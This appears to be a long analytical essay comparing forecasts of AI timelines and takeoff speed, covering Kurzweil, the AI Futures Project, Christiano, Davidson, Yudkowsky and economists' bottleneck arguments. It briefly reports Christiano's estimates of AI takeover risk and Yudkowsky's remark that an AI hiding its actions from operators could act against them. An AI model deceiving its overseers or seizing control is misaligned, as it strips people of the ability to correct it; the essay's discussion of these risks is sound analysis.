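The group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. It also gives a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. That forecast is about capability, and employers could take much longer to hand over the work. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the group wants one. It calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because it thinks companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

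The authors used several simple extrapolations, and most of these ignore any further acceleration from automation.

The extrapolation closest to the group's full model projects AI's research taste, measured on the scale of human researchers. According to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a LessWrong post that adapts the model, the extrapolation assumes that AI gains three standard deviations of taste for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. As a rough illustration, at twice that pace, an AI that matched the median researcher in September 2026 would gain six standard deviations a year. It would pass the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, in just over six months. The group's own extrapolation usually starts from a lower level of taste and gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how it handles uncertainty about the inputs.

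*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) provides some direct evidence on taste. AI models designed experiments for eight unpublished research problems, and a separate, fixed coding agent carried them out so that coding skill would not affect the result. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the experimental compute counts as having twice the expert's taste. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 times the best human attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. By this measure, the models' taste had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. That fits the group's picture well. However, the models' final scores show no change in trend. The models were also given the problems, so the test did not measure skill at choosing what to work on, which may be the hardest part of taste.

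A second extrapolation extends the trend in how much AI company staff say AI speeds up their work. It gives mid-2028, the latest of the simple estimates. The authors consider exponential growth too conservative an assumption here, but they also suspect that staff exaggerate the speedup.

A third extrapolation uses Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI does at each level of automation. Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Extending these trends gives a date of late 2027. The extrapolations are less independent than they look because they rely heavily on evidence from one company.

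The group also ran simulations with its full model, using the original range for every input, and kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In these runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. The date is later if the runs must also show a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the runs that met the first condition.

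I would be a mistake to read February 2027 as a second, independent confirmation.

The filter keeps only runs to which the model had assigned a very low probability, so if METR's estimate is too high, the filter selects the wrong runs.

The group considered both wrong inputs and wrong structure as explanations for the failure, but called its analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of its leading candidate explanations concerns coding by AI that is close to the automated-coder milestone but has not reached it. That would make sense, because the December 2025 model had moved its dates back largely by assuming small speedups before full automation, whereas METR reported a large one. On this measure, progress is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in August the group had judged overall progress to be running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

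### From AI research to everything else

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the update, Mowshowitz (2026) disagrees modestly about dates. He puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects to how the group treats the next step, from superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI. The group sees it as more AI research, so evidence that research is accelerating makes both milestones look closer. But people with long timelines often dispute this step because they think AI will need data from other fields, such as medicine or management, which it can't get by running experiments in a data centre. METR measured progress at an AI company, and its findings give these people no reason to change their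 minds about this step.

This seems right, and it makes the 35–65% forecast considerably less secure than the one for AI research. ronbodkin's version of the model shows how much the date depends on it. That version separates the ability to tell which small experiments will work at full scale from the ability to tell whether a good score reflects real value, and treats both as kinds of taste. TED-AI arrives in June 2027 if both improve at three standard deviations a year, but in February 2029 if the second improves at only half a standard deviation a year because results are so hard to check. Nobody has measured well how fast the second kind improves, though most people would find even the later date startlingly early.

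Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a widely followed podcast, adopted a milder form of the view on 13 November 2026. Earlier that year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks that AI as good as the best humans at AI research is at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. He thinks AI would then be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. His main reasons were AI's sudden success in mathematics and the evidence that it is already speeding up work at AI companies.

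Patel calls the last milestone "superintelligence", but the description matches TED-AI, which only has to equal the best experts. The two forecasts are therefore about nearly the same thing. They don't conflict, because someone who gives TED-AI a 40% chance of arriving before 2028 could easily expect it by 2030.

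## Kurzweil's view: steady exponential growth, with dates of 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029, which is now close to Patel's date and only a little later than the AI Futures Project's. He differs from them mainly about what happens next. He expects technology to speed up smoothly, without a sudden takeoff, until the singularity in 2045. He settled on both dates more than twenty years ago, largely by extrapolating the falling price of computing.

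### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century by how many instructions per second $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. The points curve upward on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

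Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last part of this chart, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Kurzweil thinks that each technology follows an S-curve, in which it improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off as it nears its limits. By then engineers have good reason to develop a replacement, which starts its own S-curve. Together, these curves look like one exponential.

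He explains the trend by two feedback loops. Engineers use today's computers to design better ones, and as computing gets cheaper, people spend more on it. His model has three quantities: knowledge of how to build computers (W), computing power per dollar (V) and spending (N). V is proportional to W. If W grows at a rate proportional to V, the result is ordinary exponential growth. If it grows at a rate proportional to N × V, and spending itself grows exponentially, then the growth rate also rises exponentially. This is doubly exponential growth. (The solution printed in the essay contains a slip, because its exponent grows only with the square of time, but the equations do give a double exponential.)

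The curve he fitted to the twentieth-century data is

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

It implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 14 months in 2000 and eight months in 2049.

Kurzweil applies the law to all technology, and to biological evolution before it. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This claim is much weaker than the one about computing because progress has no unit like calculations per dollar, which anyone can check.

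### How he gets the dates

To turn cheap computing into a date for AI, Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing power. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

Kurzweil estimates that one human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and his curve reaches that level for $1,000 in about 2023. It reaches 2 × 10²⁶, enough for ten billion brains, in about 2049. In *A singularity q + a* (Kurzweil, 2005), a set of questions and answers about *The Singularity Is Near*, he used a lower figure of 10¹⁶ for one brain and expected $1,000 to buy it by 2020. An error of a factor of 100 in the estimate would shift the date by fewer than seven doublings, or under seven years if computing power doubles annually.

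The 2029 date allows extra time to develop the software. Kurzweil expected brain scanning to give researchers effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and thought they could use these to build human-level AI by the end of the decade. The date is partly a judgement, because no formula produces it.

The 2045 date has a more explicit derivation in the 2005 book, which AI Impacts reconstructed. With the lower end of his figures, it goes roughly as follows:

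1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world spends $10¹² a year on computing, which is 10⁹ lots of $1,000.
3. Each year's new computers therefore add 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all living human brains (10¹⁰ brains × 10¹⁶).
4. By the mid-2040s $1,000 buys 10²⁶, so each year's new computers add 10³⁵, a billion times as much as all those brains.

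Kurzweil says that step 3 doesn't expand intelligence enough to be a singularity, but step 4 does. AI Impacts could not see why he draws the line there, and I can't find a reason in the arithmetic either.

By Kurzweil's figures, capacity grows a billionfold in about 14 years. A threshold of a million would therefore move the singularity to about 2040, and a threshold of one to the early 2030s. The 2045 date is much less precise than the calculation makes it look.

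Computing has also become cheaper more slowly than Kurzweil expected. He predicted that the doubling time would keep shrinking, but it has grown. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024), he reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005, and gives a doubling time of about sixteen months. Doubling every year would have given a factor of about 260,000. At sixteen months per doubling, the fifteen doublings he expected between 2005 and 2020 take until 2025, and the 33 more needed for Step 4 would take until about 2069.

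This weakens the case for the 2029 date less. AI companies train their models on huge numbers of chips, so the amount of computing power $1,000 buys does not limit them, and better algorithms have added to the gains from hardware.

### What he predicts, and what he has changed

Kurzweil predicts two milestones for 2029. One is a machine passing a Turing test, which he first predicted in 1999. He has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules he considers much harder than those of other versions of the test. He points out that the machine would have to hide some of its abilities, since instant answers to difficult mathematics would reveal that it was a machine.

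The other milestone is broader. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his prediction that AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do". In an October 2024 interview, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil: 2022-2025 Updates*, he said he meant matching or beating any human, not just a typical one, at anything. This standard is close to the AI Futures Project's TED-AI, and a machine could win him the bet without meeting it.

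Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. In his 2024 book, he keeps the date but puts more emphasis on people. He predicts that by 2045 they will have expanded their minds millions of times over by connecting them to computers. He had earlier spoken of a billionfold gain from this merger.

Kurzweil repeated his dates of 2029 and 2045 in Barcelona in March 2025, though he called 2045 "a conservative estimate". In September 2026 he still held to 2029 and to a millionfold gain in human intelligence by 2045, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Other forecasts have changed more than his. By his account, about 80% of the several hundred experts at a Stanford conference in 2000 agreed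 that human-level AI would come, but they expected it to take a century. In his 2024 book he joked that some newer forecasts put him "in the slow-timelines camp".

### Merging with machines, without a sudden break

The jacket of Kurzweil's 2024 book puts superintelligence in the 2030s, so by this report's definition his takeoff lasts between a year and a decade. That is faster than the sixteen years between his dates suggest. He allots the rest of that time to connecting people to the machines.

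In the October 2024 interview, Peter Diamandis asked why the singularity should take until 2045 if AI matches every human by 2029. Kurzweil answered that the AI of the 2030s will seem remarkable but will be like having more people around. He reserves "singularity" for the point at which people's own minds grow so much that nobody today can picture the result. He expects that, starting in the 2030s, tiny robots in the brain will link its outer layer, the neocortex, to remote computers. People would then no longer notice which thoughts came from their neurons and which from the computers. He therefore doesn't think of AI as a rival that might leave humanity behind.

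Diamandis also asked whether self-improving AI would cause an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil said no. He expected exponential growth, which he said "seems very fast". He accepts Good's feedback loop, and in 2005 he described machines redesigning themselves in ever faster cycles. But he thinks that such a loop has been running for over a century, because people have long used machines to design better machines, and that AI researchers would continue the same exponential growth.

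This is his main disagreement with Yudkowsky and the AI Futures Project, and their position seems stronger. The curve describes a period in which human brains did nearly all the creative work and did not get faster, so it provides little evidence about what happens when the designers speed up. A defender of Kurzweil could reply that chip factories and brain implants need construction and physical testing, which faster thinking shortens only in part. That is a good reason to expect the merger to take a long time, but a weaker reason to expect software to improve smoothly.

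Kurzweil also rejects a literal mathematical singularity. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, documents this in a footnote. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil preferred the equation

rate of change of A = k × A × log A,

where A stands for the technology's capability, to equations in which A is raised to a power greater than one. Those reach infinity on a particular date. His grows doubly exponentially, so the doublings keep getting shorter but A is finite on every date. He thought that the historical data already showed this pattern, and he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. The epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) even gives a ceiling, of about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second for the whole universe.

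### Three objections

One objection is that Kurzweil picks the points on his charts after the fact. This is most serious for his charts of major milestones, which run from the first cells through the Cambrian explosion to the World Wide Web. People remember recent events in more detail and divide them more finely, so almost any list will seem to show acceleration. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil responded by plotting fifteen lists from different sources, which showed a similar pattern. This shows that he didn't invent the trend, but the lists all come from modern authors who could share the same bias. The objection is weaker against the computing chart because its vertical axis is a measured quantity.

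A second objection is that exponential growth always ends. The physicist Theodore Modis argues that real growth follows S-curves, and that at what Kurzweil calls the "knee" of the curve, a process can grow by perhaps another factor of 100. A true exponential has no knee, because the point where it seems to turn upward depends on the scale of the graph. Kurzweil agrees that each technology reaches its limits, but says that a new one has taken over four times already. That record makes a fifth takeover plausible but doesn't guarantee it. In 2001 he expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to replace flat chips in the 2010s. AI companies still use silicon, though in massively parallel chips.

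The third objection is that fast hardware isn't intelligent by itself. Kurzweil has always said so, and argued that the software would come from studying the brain, since the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year. The neuroscientist David Linden replied that Kurzweil was confusing data with insight, because the data might grow exponentially while understanding grew only linearly. AI Impacts adds that Kurzweil never showed that the software would be ready by the time the hardware was.

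Linden was right about the brain, but researchers did not need to understand it to build today's models. They trained large networks on text, a method that began to work well once computing was cheap enough. In 2001 Kurzweil had mentioned a similar route as another possibility, in which neural networks would learn to read and then work through all the world's literature. Hardware mattered about as much as he thought, but largely because it made this route practical, which he had treated as secondary.

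### The record of his predictions

In 2010, Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions. He counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups together give the 86% accuracy he claims.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong organized two independent assessments, in which volunteers rated statements from Kurzweil's 1999 book on a five-point scale from true to false. They judged the predictions for 2009 to be roughly half right, and more than half of the 105 statements about 2019 to be false.

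These scores differ from his own partly because some readings of his predictions are more generous than others. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, for example, Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 computers would "disappear", that glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto the retina, and that fast wireless internet would be available everywhere at all times. Someone could count the wireless prediction as nearly right, but the retinal displays were plainly wrong. His score depends on whether the passage counts as one prediction or three, and on how much credit a near miss gets. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a commentary on his forecasts, calls him notoriously reluctant to admit mistakes.

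An overall percentage also hides how much his accuracy varies by field. His predictions about computing have often been close. In 2005 he expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2010, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. In 2001 he expected computers to read and understand documents during the 2010s, a prediction that was only a few years early. He has done much worse on biology and nanotechnology. In 2005 he expected biotechnology to make it possible to overcome most major diseases during the 2010s, and desktop machines to build almost any product from cheap raw materials in the 2020s. He now expects medicine to defeat aging by 2032, but Gefen (2026) reports in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* that scientists are "far from convinced".

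Kurzweil's 2029 forecast is mostly about computing and AI, where his record is good. His 2045 forecast, as he now states it, also depends on robots small enough to travel through the brain's blood vessels and safe enough for people to want them there.

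## The view that takeoff is fast but continuous

Kurzweil expects smooth progress, with sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity. Others who expect smooth progress think most of the change will fit into a few years. Unlike Yudkowsky in 2008, they expect slightly weaker systems to arrive first and change the world before the strongest ones exist. The best-known defender of this view is Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and previously led OpenAI's work on making AI systems do what people intend.

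### Weaker systems come first

Christiano argued for this view in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. A worse version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, so somebody usually builds it earlier. A somewhat worse general AI would also have nearly as large an effect as a better one. So before anyone has an AI that could double the world economy in a year, there should be one that makes it grow by perhaps 50% a year. Christiano guessed that a few years would separate the two.

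If he is right, the world will already be changing wildly when someone builds the first extremely powerful AI, and the builder's competitors will have systems almost as good. Yudkowsky's view implies that the world will look much as it did the year before, and that the builder might be able to overpower everyone else.

Christiano thought the history of technology mostly supported his view, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The counterargument he took most seriously was human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours but have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. If a slightly worse AI is like a chimpanzee, it will be nearly useless, and there will be no gradual build-up. Christiano answered that natural selection did not favor skill at science or engineering in chimpanzees, whereas AI companies try to make every model useful, so usefulness should rise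 more steadily. He also argued that a weaker AI would improve itself, only more slowly, so Good's feedback loop would start gradually.

### A test based on world output

Christiano also proposed a test, which AI Impacts quotes. He calls takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

World output normally grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Suppose growth is 3, 6, 12, 20, 30, 45 and 70% in successive years and reaches 100% in the eighth. Output multiplies by about 2.5 over the four years in which growth rises from 12% to 45%, so this path passes the test. If growth is instead 3, 3, 5 and 10% and then jumps to 100%, output rises by only 23% in the four years before the jump, and the path fails.

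"Slow" is an odd word for the path that passes, since it takes seven years to go from ordinary growth to an economy that doubles every year. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries and a moderate one as lasting months or years, so Christiano's slow takeoff is Bostrom's moderate one. The LessWrong post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* says people misread the label as a prediction that powerful AI is far off, and suggests "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

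History gives the test some support. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found this only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Even the Industrial Revolution counts as gradual by this standard. But estimates of output in 4000 BC are very rough, and history contains few large accelerations.

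### Davidson's model

Christiano's argument doesn't establish how fast takeoff will be. The researcher Tom Davidson tried to calculate this in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, published in 2023 by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization.

Davidson measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means automation would be profitable and firms could reorganize for it within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough chips to run the copies the work needs. About half of the world's $100 trillion of output pays for labour, so the starting point corresponds to roughly $10 trillion a year. This period comes before takeoff in the usual sense, and Davidson expected that takeoff to last less than a year.

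The model assumes that AI learns tasks in order of difficulty, with harder tasks needing more effective compute in the largest training run. Davidson's best guess was that the easiest 20% of tasks would need 10³² operations with 2020 algorithms and the full set would need 10³⁶, a 10,000-fold gap. He thought anything from tenfold to a hundred-million-fold was plausible, because the evidence is weak and points in different directions. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cover the gap, which would make it about 90,000-fold. Evidence from human brains suggests a smaller gap. People with brains 10% larger score perhaps 5 IQ points higher, and if that relationship held all the way to a brain ten times as large (he calls this extrapolating "heroically"), the gap would be only about a hundredfold.

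The simulation then repeats these steps:

1. Multiply the quality of algorithms, the computing power per dollar and the money spent to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Work out what share of tasks an AI trained with that much can do, and whether there are enough chips to run it.
3. Give AI that share of the work in software research, chip research and the rest of the economy.
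4. Calculate how much faster algorithms, chips and world output now improve.
5. Put the better algorithms, better chips and larger budget into the next training run.

Step 4 works roughly as follows. If AI takes over half of the tasks in a research project, people can concentrate on the other half, so they get through twice as much. AI can also do far more of its own half than people ever did, although the human half then holds everything up. For a share x of the tasks, Davidson's best guess is that total output rises by a factor between

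1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³.

Automating 20% of the tasks gives a boost of 1.25 to about 2 times, automating half gives 2 to 8 times, and automating three quarters gives 4 to 64 times. Most of the acceleration therefore comes late, even though AI takes over the tasks steadily.

Human investment also rises. Davidson assumes investors "wake up" once AI can automate about 6% of tasks. The share of the world's chips used in the largest training run then roughly triples each year until it reaches a ceiling, and world spending on chips doubles about every three years.

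Without automation, the crossing takes about eight years in a simple calculation and about twelve in a more careful simulation. Including AI's own contribution cuts the simulated time to five years. Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs and discarded combinations implying that AI could already do much more than it visibly could in 2023. This favoured smaller gaps, and the median fell to about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than twelve and a half years. After allowing for things the model leaves out, such as deployment delays and data gathering, his own median was still three years, but the range was wider, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years.

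I trust the model's structure more than its three-year figure. The size of the gap is close to a guess, and it matters more than almost anything else in the model. The starting point is also hard to observe, because it depends on what firms could automate within a year if they tried, which economic statistics don't show.

### What Davidson has revised

In the same simulations, the median date for full automation is 2043. Davidson has since updated strongly towards shorter timelines. He explains in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), written on 18 November for Forethought, that METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests AI is speeding up AI research more than he had expected and is also improving faster.

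He has changed his mind less about what happens after full automation. The evidence has made him moderately more inclined to expect an intelligence explosion, but he finds it far from overwhelming and is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project. He still thinks a shortage of chips for experiments could limit progress to several times today's pace.

Davidson gave no new estimate for the time from 20% to 100%, but his 2023 results suggest which way it should move. When he reran the simulations with a much lower estimate of the compute that general AI needs, the median date moved up to 2033 and the median takeoff shrank from 2.9 years to 1.7. If general AI is easier to build, the compute gap can't be as large, and companies can cross more of it by putting a larger share of the world's chips into one training run. So in this model, someone who shortens their timelines for that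 reason should usually expect a faster takeoff too.

### Continuous and still very fast

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares fast but continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest. Each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away, but the face is so steep that nobody would want to ski down it. Effective compute would have to grow about 29% a month to cross a 10,000-fold gap in three years. No single month would look like a break with the past, but by the end of the three years AI could do all cognitive work.

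Davidson's model also shows how quickly the economic warning could pass. These are the median doubling times in his main simulations, in years:

| Time before AI can automate all cognitive tasks | World output doubles in | Algorithms become twice as efficient in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 21.1 | 2.9 |
| 5 years | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 0.7 | 0.2 |

A takeoff can be continuous and still be too fast for Christiano to call it slow. In the model, the economy is growing at about 9% a year five years before the end, which is remarkable but not unheard of for a single country. A smooth curve through the output figures implies that world output grows by roughly 85 or 90% in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins. This falls just short of the doubling that Christiano's test requires, even though the model has no jumps. The exact result means little, because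 the figures are medians taken separately at each date, and Davidson thinks the output growth is too fast since the model ignores delays in deployment.

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) asks how quickly physical technologies like batteries and robotics would advance once AI could do all of their scientists' intellectual work. She measures this in years of progress, at the old human pace, per calendar year. On the fast view, AI improves itself in software for some months while the physical world hardly changes, and then centuries' worth of technological progress happens within months or less. On the "slow" view, self-improvement also requires automated factories and chip production, so people see physical signs of it before AI can replace every scientist, though the world still becomes unrecognizable within years. Cotra suspects that most people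 who aren't worried about AI hold neither view and expect no takeoff at all.

Christiano expects takeoff to be continuous but still considers the near-term risk high. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November 2026 by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world as humans do now, and that a person who tried to stop them would have as much success as one who tried to stop the US military. He put the chance over those three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible, but he hopes the real figure is lower because governments may slow development. He thought much of the risk lay beyond the first year, but saw meaningful risk within six to twelve months.

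A week later he gave one-year estimates in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He put the risk of takeover within the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed without precautions that would slow them much. He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year on the current trajectory if nobody slows down. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen.

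These timelines are much shorter than the ones he used to hold. In the 2023 episode *Paul Christiano*, he told Patel that there was a 15% chance of very powerful AI by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano attributes the change partly to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month, and partly to METR's findings. His account of the mechanism, the automation of AI research, has changed much less. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, it is close to what Christiano might have described in 2016. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that his main disagreement with Christiano is over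 how far AI research can speed itself up on a fixed stock of chips.

Christiano doubts that people could use the time a gradual ramp should give them to react. If a company slowed down because its models were becoming dangerous, somebody could steal the models or the methods and carry on. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough, and thinks that fixing the security would take months, possibly six to twelve. By his figures, the ramp may be over by then. He admits that few people share this view.

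His forecast is also hard to reconcile with his 2018 test. World output has not come close to doubling in the past four years, since growth of 3% a year adds up to less than 13%. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and output doubled during 2028, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition. The first half of his argument has held up well, because each generation of models has been useful before a better one replaced it. But the gradual improvement has appeared in what the models can do and hardly at all in world output.

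Part of the explanation may be that firms take years to reorganize around a new tool, and a takeoff that happened mostly inside AI companies wouldn't be slowed by that delay. World output could then be a poor warning sign, because an AI could become dangerous well before it spread through the economy.

### Smooth inputs and sudden results

Yudkowsky replied to Christiano's essay in 2021. He accepted that one can always find some quantity that rose smoothly, but denied that this makes the results smooth. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining but produced very little power. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used mostly familiar techniques but still broke the trend in how well computers played. He also thought that an AI able to hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would behave quite differently from one able to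 hide everything, because only the second could expect to get away with acting against them.

Arithmetic supports him. Suppose a job has 20 steps and is worthless unless all of them are right. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12% of such jobs. At 95% it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. Anyone who looked only at finished jobs would see AI go from nearly useless to fairly reliable while its accuracy at each step rose by nine percentage points.

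Something like this may have happened in mathematics in 2026. AI had been getting better at it for years, and then many research results came within weeks. Steady improvement could have produced this without a sudden change in the models, by carrying them past the level at which attempts to prove open problems start to succeed.

Christiano's side can reply that the economy contains a huge number of jobs, which vary in length and in how much error they tolerate. AI becomes good enough to do them at different times, so its total value rises much more smoothly than its value in any one job. People can also check an unreliable system's work, which makes the system valuable before it can finish a job alone.

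This is a good reply for the economy as a whole. It is weaker for AI research, because crossing the threshold there speeds up every other field, and averaging across other jobs doesn't smooth out that effect. But AI research also consists of many tasks, and METR estimates that AI has already sped up Anthropic's progress. That speedup is expected if AI takes over the tasks gradually, but not if it contributes almost nothing until it can replace the researchers entirely.

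The comparison with chimpanzees is harder to answer. Yudkowsky agreed that evolution didn't select for engineering ability, but thought this made the human case more striking. Selection for skills like chipping stone axes produced a brain that could also design nuclear plants, with fairly few genetic changes. So a small change in design has opened up a vast range of abilities at least once, and AI developers might come across another such change. Christiano explained why evolution could have missed the intermediate steps, but he didn't show that AI developers will find them. Davidson gave about a 6% chance of a substantial jump around human level, meaning more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate arriving all at once.

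## The view that the whole economy must be automated first

Most forecasters who expect a fast takeoff think AI will transform AI research first and everything else soon afterwards. Some economists and AI researchers doubt that the rest will follow so soon. They accept that AI could eventually make the world economy grow ten times as fast as it does now. But they think AI would first have to do nearly all the work, including physical work, and that automating AI research won't make that happen quickly.

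### Erdil and Kokotajlo

In a discussion with Kokotajlo that Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. They disagree mainly about whether a software-only explosion will fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks this is 10–20% likely in the next three years, and Kokotajlo thinks it is more than 50% likely. Kokotajlo also expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once AI does all of the research.

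Erdil's two forecasts imply that he is quite optimistic about ordinary progress. If he gives an explosion by 2029 a 15% chance, and an explosion would bring full automation well before 2040, then it accounts for 15 points of his 50% chance of full automation by 2040. The other 35 points must come from futures without an explosion by 2029, so full automation by 2040 still has a chance of about 41% in those futures.

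Erdil used to expect a longer wait. In April 2025, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, he gave a median of about twenty years for the full automation of remote work, or around 2045. He saw no trend pointing to AI automating everything within two or three years, and he thought a software-only explosion unlikely. He also expected trouble from Moravec's paradox, the observation that some tasks that are easy for people, such as handling objects, are hard for machines. If "full automation" in his later forecast includes physical work, it is a harder milestone than the one he used in 2025, so his forecast has moved by more than five years.

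Patel had expected a debate, but the two agreed that the gap between their probabilities is not huge, and that on either estimate society needs a realistic plan for how AI could transform the world. They also agreed that antagonizing China is a mistake if making superintelligence go well may require a global treaty. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, and they disagreed about how well very powerful AIs would treat people and how much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed.

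### Weak links

The economic argument for a long wait starts from William Baumol's 1967 observation about uneven productivity growth. When an industry becomes much more productive, its products get cheap and its share of the economy often shrinks, with farming the standard example. Spending shifts towards services that have hardly become more productive, which holds down overall growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) and concluded that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

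Suppose making a product requires ten tasks, each taking an hour of work. A machine then does nine of them instantly and for free. Each unit now takes one hour of work, so the same workforce can make ten times as many. Making the machine better at those nine tasks would not raise output further, because the tenth still takes an hour.

Even the tenfold gain requires everyone to move to the tenth task. If the other workers can't do it, output doesn't rise at all, because the people who already did it were working at full capacity.

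Real economies are a little more flexible, because people can partly make up for a shortage of one thing with more of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0 the tasks must come in fixed proportions, as in the example. At σ = 1 or above, infinite output on a single task would be enough to make total output infinite. For values in between, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate the effect of making some tasks infinitely productive while nothing else changes:

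output rises by a factor of (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)),

where s is those tasks' share of total costs. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, let people and equipment move to the remaining tasks. This multiplies the gain by a further 1 / (1 − s), which is ten when s is 90%:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output if nobody moves | Output if everyone moves |
|---|---|---|
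| 0 | unchanged | 10 times |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |

So the two papers can seem to disagree more than they do. The first column fits a sudden change better, since a laid-off programmer can't start work as an electrician the next week. The second is closer to what would happen if workers had a decade or two to retrain.

The value of σ matters at least as much. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. At that value, making a third of the economy infinitely productive, which is their rough figure for all cognitive labour, raises output by less than 20% if no workers move to other tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 and think a value below about a third could prevent an enormous gain. But those estimates are for substitution between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti point out that this differs from substitution between tasks, because firms also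 respond to higher wages by automating more tasks. That response pushes the estimates above the value for tasks alone, which favours a lower figure such as 0.3.

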